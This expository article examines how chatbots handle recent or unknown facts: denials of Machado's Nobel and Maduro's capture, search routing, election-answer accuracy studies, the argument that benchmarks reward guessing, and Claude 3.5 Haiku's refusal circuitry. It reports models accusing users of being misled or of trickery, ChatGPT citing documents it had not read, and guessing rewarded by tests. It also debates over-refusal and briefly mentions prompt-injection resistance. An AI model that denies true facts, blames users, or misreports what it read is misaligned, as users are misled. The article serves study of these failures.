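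| Chance that Machado won | Missing record wrongly counted against it | Missing record ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 0.02% | 2% |
| After the question | 0.4% | 29% |
| After the newspaper passage | 45% | 99% |

If the record is ignored, the question alone makes the prize a serious possibility, and the passage makes it nearly certain. Even with its first mistake, ChatGPT should have put the chance close to 50% after reading the passage, which is far too high for a flat denial. So it made a second mistake by giving the newspaper too little weight.

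ChatGPT may not have reasoned this way. Its training text would have contained many lists of Peace Prize winners without Machado, along with articles about her Sakharov Prize, and these make "did not receive" a likely continuation. Training a model to challenge false premises could make the error more likely, since the model can't easily tell a true premise about a recent event from a false one.

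### Working out what the model has missed

A model can often estimate how much it has missed if it knows roughly when its training data ends, because companies commonly put the current date in a chatbot's hidden instructions. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a list checked in June, gives a cutoff of December 2025 for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released less than five months later. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out in May 2026 with a cutoff of January 2025, 16 months earlier.

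Training data also covers the last months before the cutoff thinly, because people go on writing about an event for years. Anthropic publishes two dates for its models, the end of the training data and the end of the period the model knows well. If a model has no record of an event from those last months, that is also weak evidence that the event didn't happen.

In a conversation on 6 January 2026, a model whose training data ends in August 2025 is missing more than four months of events, including October, when the Nobel committee almost always announces a Peace Prize. The model can infer that someone probably won the 2025 prize, even though its training data doesn't include the result. Earp's question supplies a name, and nothing the model learned in training conflicts with it, because winning the Sakharov Prize in 2024 doesn't prevent anyone from winning a Nobel in 2025.

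Without search, a good reply would have been that Machado won the Sakharov Prize in 2024, that the 2025 Peace Prize was awarded after the model's training data ended, and that she may well have won it. The model could then have described her earlier work as a likely reason for the award. With search available, it should have looked up the answer.

### Why a chatbot with search may not use it

ChatGPT had made a similar mistake three days earlier. On the morning of Maduro's capture, Wired asked four chatbots about it, according to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Wired used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", and the search company Perplexity's chatbot also denied it. Gemini and Claude answered correctly.

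Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Claude first wrote that the capture hadn't happened as of its January 2025 cutoff. It then searched, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events. Claude's training data, like ChatGPT's, didn't cover the capture, but Claude treated its cutoff as a reason to check.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, found a couple of hours later that ChatGPT no longer made the error. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, he supposes that OpenAI's staff had patched it by hand. Researchers at Columbia University instead conclude, in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches the web. When they asked it Wired's question on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly,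 and they considered it unlikely that OpenAI had retrained the model in two days.

Searching costs money and slows down the reply, so the companies use automated routing to decide which questions need it, but they don't disclose how the routing works. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to it. Inconsistent routing would also explain how ChatGPT could answer correctly about Maduro on 5 January and incorrectly about Machado on the 6th, though neither Marcus nor the Columbia researchers could see its internal workings.

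Earp's question was probably hard to identify as one that needed a web search. AbstentionBench's questions about outdated information often contain a clue such as "the latest season", whereas "why did Machado win the Nobel?" reads like a question about history. A system must detect that the fact may be recent before it searches, and nothing in the model's stored knowledge indicates this. Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* retells a similar story about a writer who mentioned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, while using ChatGPT for editing. ChatGPT interrupted to say that the mayor was Eric Adams, Mamdani's predecessor.

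CJR is generous to call Perplexity's denial of Maduro's capture technically accurate. CJR reasons that Perplexity described him as president "as of late 2025", but in the same reply Perplexity stated that there had been no invasion. The article is right that such replies do extra harm by blaming the user. Perplexity attributed the story to misinformation, and ChatGPT told Earp that a newspaper had misled him.

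### Search results that look like fiction

A model that searches the web may still treat what it finds as fake. The forum post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (February 2026) quotes reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro wrote before answering. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model found news from 2026 and wrote that this news "screams alternate reality or satire". When asked about the year's most surprising events, it raised the possibility that the system clock was wrong or that somebody was testing it. Its final answers were still nearly always reasonable, and it correctly named Pete Hegseth as the department's head.

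The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy saw a stronger version of this in an early test of Gemini 3 with search off. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model denied that it was 2025 and accused him of trickery, then apologised once it had internet access.

One reader of the forum post suggested that Gemini's suspicion might be a side effect of training it to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to take control of a model. Nobody has tested this. Some scepticism towards web pages is necessary, but a true report about the past year can be as surprising as a fabricated one. In another comment, a reader proposed telling models during training that search results will one day look strange to them, as the news would to someone who had spent months in a cave.

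### From declining to answering

Chatbots used to avoid many of these errors by declining to discuss the news. In early 2024 the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, asked two chatbots for the top five headlines from 150 news websites in ten countries. Its paper *‘I’m unable to’* reports that Google's Bard, now called Gemini, returned no headlines 95% of the time. The paid version of ChatGPT, which had web access, returned none in just over half of cases, and only 8–10% of the headlines requested matched a current top story.

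Many of these refusals occurred because ChatGPT couldn't open the page, and had little to do with what it knew. It returned no news for 86% of requests about websites that blocked it, compared with 20% for websites that didn't, so "I'm unable to" was often accurate.

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger study with the BBC on the answers chatbots gave. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that journalists marked more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. According to ASIS International, the answers came from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and the journalists came from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries.

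They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a result that newspapers repeated widely. But that figure includes sourcing problems, which affected 31% of answers, and Gemini accounted for a large part of it. The Sofia Globe's *Study* gives Gemini's overall rate as 76%. If each chatbot supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

Twenty percent of answers had major accuracy problems, including invented and outdated details. In one example from The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope several months after his death. The error about Machado is the same, except that it involved a new fact rather than a change to an old one.

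EBU (2025) announced that the broadcasters were looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of replies to news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Some of the increase may be because chatbots that stop declining to answer have more opportunities to be wrong.

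### Voting rules in the 2026 midterms

Voting rules are a good test of search because the answers are public but change often, and an outdated page can look current. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Researchers took common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races, with an average of about ten citations per answer.

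Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. Some of these errors were harmless, but 5.9% of the answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Claude was wrong or outdated in a third of its answers about voting, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. The other four services averaged about 7%, assuming every service supplied the same number of answers. Claude had handled Maduro's capture better than ChatGPT in January, so one good reply about breaking news was a poor guide to its accuracy on voting rules, though the models had also changed in between.

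The services declined, failed or returned nothing for 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. These questions have official answers, so in most of the extra Spanish cases the services probably failed to find or use them.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, reports a similar error rate. It classed 6% of English answers as outdated, another 6% as inaccurate, and a further 16% as incomplete or unclear. ISD picked states partly because their election rules had recently changed or might soon change, which should make outdated answers more common there than in the country as a whole.

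Other tests produced higher figures because they counted different things. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. An answer that makes ten claims has more chances to fail on this measure than one that gives only a deadline.

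The same chatbots would probably have done worse without search, though none of these rates measures that. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief* (2026) informally compares answers with and without search. When chatbots searched, their answers about the race for governor included breaking news within hours. Some that relied on training data discussed a candidate's 2020 presidential run without mentioning that the candidate was now running for governor.

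### Pages that copy one another

Search also brings errors from the web into answers. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots wrote more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many errors came from websites that appeared to have been written with AI.

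This can create a loop in which a chatbot makes an error, a website publishes it, and another chatbot cites the website. The second answer looks better supported than the first, although nobody has checked the claim.

Copies also make a claim look more certain than it is. Suppose two registration deadlines seem equally likely, and a page is nine times as likely to give the right one as the wrong one. If three pages checked the date independently and agree, there is a 99.9% chance that it is right. If two of them copied the third, the chance is only 90%. Newspapers that repeated the Nobel odds without giving a date or naming a bookmaker caused a milder form of the same problem.

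One remedy is to give the chatbot a chosen source. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced a partnership with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies voting information, to display registration rules and polling places. The Washington Post found significant errors despite such partnerships. Chatbots can also send people to the official website, but States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI did this less than half the time.

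### What search can and cannot supply

Search works best when someone has published the answer and the chatbot can open the page. Otherwise, search can still find useful information, but not the answer.

| Why the answer is missing | What search can find | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Newer than the training data | Reports of the event, often within hours | Details that reporters don't have yet |
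| Obscure | A page that records the fact | Facts that are only on paper or on blocked websites |
| Changing, or differing between sources | Recent figures with dates | Which source is right, if none explains its method |
| Undisclosed | The date of the announcement, and outsiders' guesses | The secret |
| Undecided | Odds, polls and relevant news | The outcome |
| Never recorded | Historians' statements that no record survives | The fact |
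| False premise | The real person or prize that the user may have meant | Proof that an unfamiliar thing doesn't exist |

A search for an undisclosed fact, such as a prize jury's secret shortlist, returns predictions, and a chatbot can present one of them with a link that makes it look like reporting. For undecided facts, search may add only a little information. In the World Cup test, it improved the models' forecasts only slightly.

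An empty search result, like a gap in the training data, is stronger evidence against a claim when a page would be likely to exist if the claim were true. Newspapers everywhere cover the Nobel Prize, so finding no reports that Machado had won would be strong evidence that she hadn't. Finding nothing about a new rule in one county's elections office would be much weaker evidence that the rule didn't exist.

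The search also has to work. In October 2026, Rob Tow asked ChatGPT to examine the documents in the essay archive on his website. *An Epistemic Failure* (Tow, 2026) recounts that ChatGPT failed to open some pages and concluded that the site was blocking it, although the pages were online and Tow could see them. ChatGPT then gave him advice, with citations, about documents it had not read.

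## "Why Language Models Hallucinate": the argument that tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) tries to explain why models so often guess when they could admit they don't know a fact. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang wrote the paper at OpenAI, with Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

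"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that initial training on text leads a model to produce plausible falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern. Later training is supposed to remove these, but according to the paper they persist because developers mostly judge models by tests in which a guess can earn a point and "I don't know" can't.

### From producing answers to judging them

A base model, the product of initial training, imitates text. Kalai and colleagues prove that it will produce some false statements even if every statement in its training text is true. Their proof links producing true statements to the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

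Call the set of valid statements V and the set of plausible errors E, with |V| and |E| for the number of statements in each. Any base model can serve as a judge: look up the probability it gives to a statement, and accept the statement if this is more than 1/|E|. Then try the judge on a mix that is half true statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half errors picked at random. The theorem is

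err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is the probability that the model produces a false statement, err_iiv is the share of the mix that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and δ is a measure of miscalibration.

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the model has no evidence favoring any date, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below that, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the mix, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

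The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts an error, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the mix, so the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears there. If the judge rejects a true statement, the model must have given that statement a probability of at most 1/|E|. All such statements together get at most |V|/|E|, and unless the model is miscalibrated, the rest of the probability they should have had goes to errors.

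The factor of two comes from the half-and-half mix, and the theorem would hold for a model that produced whole sentences at once. In Live Science, Wei Xing wrongly attributes the factor to mistakes that accumulate as a model predicts one word after another.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training distribution. Training should keep δ small because, if the two totals differed, rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's training score. Much the same reasoning explains why Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated. δ measures calibration in how often the model produces statements, not in the confidence it states. A model can be calibrated in this sense without knowing the answer, as the example with 365 equally likely dates shows.

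The theorem has to be consistent with models that make no errors. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their student notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the theorem against a model that always replies "I don't know". This model puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound drops to about zero. A perfect copy of the training distribution would also make no errors, but learning one would take a prohibitive amount of text.

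### Facts seen only once

For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that depends on the *singleton rate*, the share of birthday mentions in the training text that are the only one for their person. Suppose the text mentions birthdays 100 million times. One million well-known people have 80 mentions each, and 20 million others have one each, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is then 20 million out of 100 million, or 20%, even though 95% of the people have only one mention.

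These single mentions indicate how much the text has missed. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text contains nothing about that person's birthday. A new mention from the same source is statistically almost the same as the removed one, so there is about a 20% chance that it concerns somebody the text never covered. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If the model names a date for each of those people, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so its overall error rate will be 0.20 × 364/365 ≈ 19.9%.

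The bound therefore predicts errors about people who are missing from the text, not about the 20 million who appear once. It would hold even if a model remembered every mention perfectly. Real models should do worse because they forget many facts they have seen once, as Chang and colleagues observed.

The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

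where sr is the singleton rate, |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. With 100 million mentions it gives 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 18.0%, minus δ. With only a million mentions and the same singleton rate, it falls to 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in the larger example, so the bound can't be raised by much.

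A base model abstains only as often as abstentions appear in its training text, so abstaining doesn't prevent these errors. An obituary gives a date of birth, so a base model completing an obituary gives one too. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, gave a similar bound but did not cover questions or "I don't know" replies.

The result rests on several assumptions:

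- The training text contains no errors.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- Each answer is random and unrelated to the others.
- Users' questions follow the same distribution as the training text.

Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text is faulty, when facts have several wordings or when users ask different questions. The first two seem right, but different questions could also be easier. If users ask mostly about celebrities, the error rate will be far below 20%. Many real facts also follow a partial pattern that helps a model guess, as when a name suggests a nationality.

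Miao and Kearns tested the bound in simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They report that the hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. This fits the theorem, since greater miscalibration (a larger δ) lowers the bound. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, the relationship can also be used to estimate a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate from simple counts of its training data.

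Rarity doesn't explain every error. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, although spelling follows a clear pattern. The model reads tokens instead of letters, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got the count right by spelling out the word. Models are also notorious for inventing scholarly references, which is harder to explain because researchers publicise their papers, so most titles should appear several times in training text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

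### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Companies train base models further before releasing them, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests works against this by rewarding guesses. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, a guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever q is above zero. A model that guesses 10,000 unknown birthdays will get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, and it will outscore a model that admits it doesn't know any of them.

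"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten tests used on four prominent leaderboards and finds that nine give no credit for abstaining. These nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score lower than an invented answer.

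OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting even 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead.

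### A threshold stated in the question

The proposed remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t with each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

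which is positive only when q is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, which is the figure in the *Nature* article.)

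Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers. India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine do this, and the American SAT used to. Kalai and colleagues would change the usual practice in AI research by stating the penalty in the prompt and adding it to the main tests, instead of creating more special tests of hallucination.

When a test doesn't state its penalty, its ranking favors a particular level of caution, as the comparison of Fable 5.2 and Argon on AA-Omniscience showed. If the penalty were stated, a single model could be the best at every threshold. The *Nature* article calls stating the penalty an "open rubric".

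Running the same questions at several thresholds also shows roughly how confident a model is, even if it never states a number. If a model that follows the thresholds answers a question at t = 0.5 but declines it at t = 0.75, its confidence must be between 50% and 75%. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*.

The scheme is less suitable for undecided questions. A model that gave Can Xue an 11% chance of winning the Nobel Prize should decline to name a winner at any of the three higher thresholds, and its reply would then omit its probability estimates. For such questions, a Brier or logarithmic score on stated probabilities is more informative.

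### An experiment with four models

In the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise it says "I don't know". The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Right minus wrong, before → after |
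|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

The method removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but accuracy fell for every model. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the method improved every model's score.

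The penalty had this effect even though the prompt didn't mention it, so the experiment supports penalties more clearly than it supports announcing them. Kalai and colleagues report that with an open rubric the method helped at every penalty, including zero, but at zero they used a different version, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The gain at zero therefore shows the value of a second attempt, not of abstention.

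### Does grading cause hallucination?

According to the 2025 paper's abstract, language models hallucinate because training and evaluation procedures "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". OpenAI's summary, published a day later, is milder, saying that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The two are compatible because, on this account, false statements originate in the initial training, and test scores then influence which data, methods and models developers keep.

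That influence is the least documented part of the argument. The experiment shows that an abstaining model loses accuracy, but not that any company has rejected a more careful model for this reason. Companies evidently give up some accuracy on factual tests. OpenAI itself released GPT-5-thinking-mini, which was slightly less accurate than its predecessor on SimpleQA but made far fewer errors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already declining 35% of SimpleQA's questions in 2024.

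Most of the ten tests also have little to do with recalling facts. Training a model to always submit a software patch won't necessarily make it invent birthdays, though it might if, as Ravikumar argues, training teaches a general habit of producing something. Rewards used in training act on the model directly, so experiments with them, such as Shi and colleagues' work on unanswerable mathematics problems, provide better evidence.

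There is fairly good evidence that rewarding answers teaches models to guess, but much weaker evidence that companies use such rewards mainly because of public leaderboards.

### Could developers train abstention anyway?

Developers choose their own training rewards, so they can penalise wrong answers in training however public tests are scored. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without badly harming performance, particularly in larger models.

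Kalai and colleagues agree that effective methods exist, but argue that using one can lower a model's headline scores, which makes companies less willing to adopt it. That is plausible, but in their 2025 abstract they also claim that changing the scoring of the main tests is the only way to address the problem. GPT-5-thinking-mini is evidence against that stronger claim. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is too, although that test penalizes wrong answers, which may partly explain the low rate.

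### Would users accept more refusals?

InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who noticed that GPT-5-thinking-mini's results meant it would answer "I don't know" more than half the time, and wrote that "Nobody would use something that did that". Xing similarly expects users would abandon ChatGPT if it gave this reply to 30% of queries, and draws a comparison with an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engage less with the display when it flags uncertain measurements.

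Both figures probably exaggerate how often a careful chatbot would decline to answer. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so a 52% abstention rate there doesn't imply a similar rate for ordinary questions. Xing presents 30% as a conservative estimate based on the paper, but the paper doesn't estimate how often users ask unanswerable questions, and its 20% figure for birthdays is a made-up example.

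The underlying worry is still reasonable. People may well prefer a confident answer, at least until they discover that it was wrong, but neither Kalai and colleagues nor their critics measured what users prefer. Instead of flatly refusing, a model can hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask a question back, all of which the 2025 paper mentions. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a true and fairly useful answer about Kalai's birthday. A user who wants a best guess can also ask for one by lowering the confidence threshold.

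### Do models know how confident they should be?

The remedy works only if a model can tell whether its confidence is above t. OpenAI argues that this can be easier than answering correctly. For example, a small model that can't read Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that can read a little has to estimate its confidence in its answer.

The *Nature* article offers some encouraging evidence in another comparison between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. Without special instructions, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of SimpleQA's questions and got 16.0% right. When prompted to make its best guess, it declined only 1.5%, but its accuracy rose only to 21.8%. If its other answers stayed about the same, just 9% of the extra guesses were right (5.8 out of 61.7 percentage points), compared with 43% of its earlier answers, so it had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. With the guesses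 included, it narrowly overtook o4-mini, which got 20.2%.

Results at higher penalties were much worse. In all cases but one, the four models in the main experiment abstained more as the threshold rose. That is better than what *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found, but it wasn't enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero unless it used the two-answer method. Always saying "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the prompt had made clear that answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

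An announced penalty is therefore not enough by itself. The models were either overconfident or poor at using their uncertainty to decide whether to answer, and training would have to correct that. Repeated tests with such penalties might push developers to make that correction, as Kalai and colleagues hope.

Xing's other objection is that estimating confidence by comparing several answers takes more computation. The two-answer method needs three runs of the model per question instead of one. But other methods need less computation, such as Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), which doesn't require the model to write any extra answers.

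### Is hallucination unavoidable?

The theorem applies to any model, but it implies errors only for models with a small δ, which Kalai and colleagues expect only in base models. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The paper therefore doesn't show hallucinations to be "mathematically inevitable", although Xing writes that it does. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

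The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for the chatbots people use. It explains where the false statements come from, but the argument about tests is needed to explain why they remain.

A separate argument, made in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), is that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee a baseline rate of hallucination in any language model, which grading then makes worse. Part of this is trivially true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* points out that a model that gives every possible string some probability will occasionally produce a false one, but that probability could be one in a billion, too low for anyone to notice. Other limits are real but don't force a false answer. For example, no model can decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key, but it can say that it can't decrypt it.

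A model can't answer every question and never be wrong. OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Theorists have proved a related trade-off for broad classes of languages, in which a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. Abstaining avoids the errors but leaves some answerable questions unanswered, and the practical dispute is about how many.

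### Which tests now have a penalty

AA-Omniscience, released two months after the 2025 paper, is close to what Kalai and colleagues wanted, except that its prompt doesn't state the one-point penalty for wrong answers. Anthropic used the same scoring, under the name "net score", in its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. This scoring implies that a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. Kalai and colleagues consider that threshold wrong for some purposes but arguably better than the usual threshold of zero.

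The *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues mentions no change in how the ten tests they reviewed are scored, though they examined the leaderboards in June 2025 and one leaderboard has since stopped updating. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, comes closest to such a change because it publishes a calibration error, but its main score is still accuracy. Kalai and colleagues don't accept calibration error as a substitute, because a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

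Epoch AI tells models taking SimpleQA Verified that the test is a guessing game. This is an open rubric with a threshold of zero, and adding runs at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 would implement the full proposal. Kalai and colleagues concede that even this would leave out something important, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. Someone asking how much weight a lift can carry won't mention a threshold of 0.9, so the model has to infer from the question that a wrong answer could do serious harm.

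## Claude 3.5 Haiku: how a model tells a familiar name from an unfamiliar one

Kalai and colleagues explain why a model might learn to guess. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined what happens inside a model when it declines a question. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and found that it declines by default and that recognising a name suppresses this default. This goes wrong when Haiku recognises the name but hasn't learned the fact it was asked for.

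### Features and how researchers trace them

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. Researchers instead look for *features*, which are directions in the model's internal activity that each track a single concept, such as Texas or capital cities.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model that imitates Haiku's MLP layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They labelled features by reading the text that activates them. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features strengthen or weaken one another as the model computes the next token.

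For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by altering activity in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

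### Declining by default

Without the chat format, Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It had no information about anyone with that name, but a sentence like that nearly always continues with a sport. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure called Michael Batkin.

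The researchers traced the first token of that apology. The question activates features that make naming a sport more likely, but a group of "can't answer" features affects the reply more strongly. These features are typically active in text where a chatbot corrects a user's premise or says that it lacks information. They get part of their input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant, so they seem to be on by default. The rest comes from features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

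Haiku therefore doesn't have to detect that it is ignorant. It declines unless something indicates that it knows the answer.

The "can't answer" group covers both false premises and missing information, so its activity alone doesn't determine which kind of reply is needed.

### Switching the features on and off

Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. Features for Jordan activate more general features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The researchers tested this explanation by strengthening or weakening features while Haiku replied.

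| Request | Normal reply | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Weaken "known answer" | Sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Strengthen "unknown name" | Does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | Hallucinates |
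| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he didn't write | Weaken "known answer" | Eventually declines |

Most of these results fit the account. But strengthening the "unknown name" features should have made Haiku more likely to decline the question about Jordan, and it still didn't decline. The researchers also had to change the features by much more than they normally vary to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

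### A familiar name with a missing fact

The last two rows of the table show how the default can fail. Haiku said it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. For Karpathy, who is much better known, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that other people wrote.

None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active for Batson, but several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Haiku apparently recognised Karpathy's name and suppressed its refusal even though it had no paper to name. When the researchers substantially weakened the active "known answer" features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku declined to answer.

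A famous name could cause the same error in a question about a literary prize. In a hypothetical example, a user asks which novel won Kazuo Ishiguro the Winifred Holtby Memorial Prize, a former British award for regional fiction. The answer is *A Pale View of Hills*. Ishiguro is a Nobel laureate, so his name would probably suppress the refusal even if the model had never learned about this prize. The model might then give *The Remains of the Day*, his best-known novel. It would be more likely to decline if it didn't recognise the winner's name.

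### What the tracing leaves unexplained

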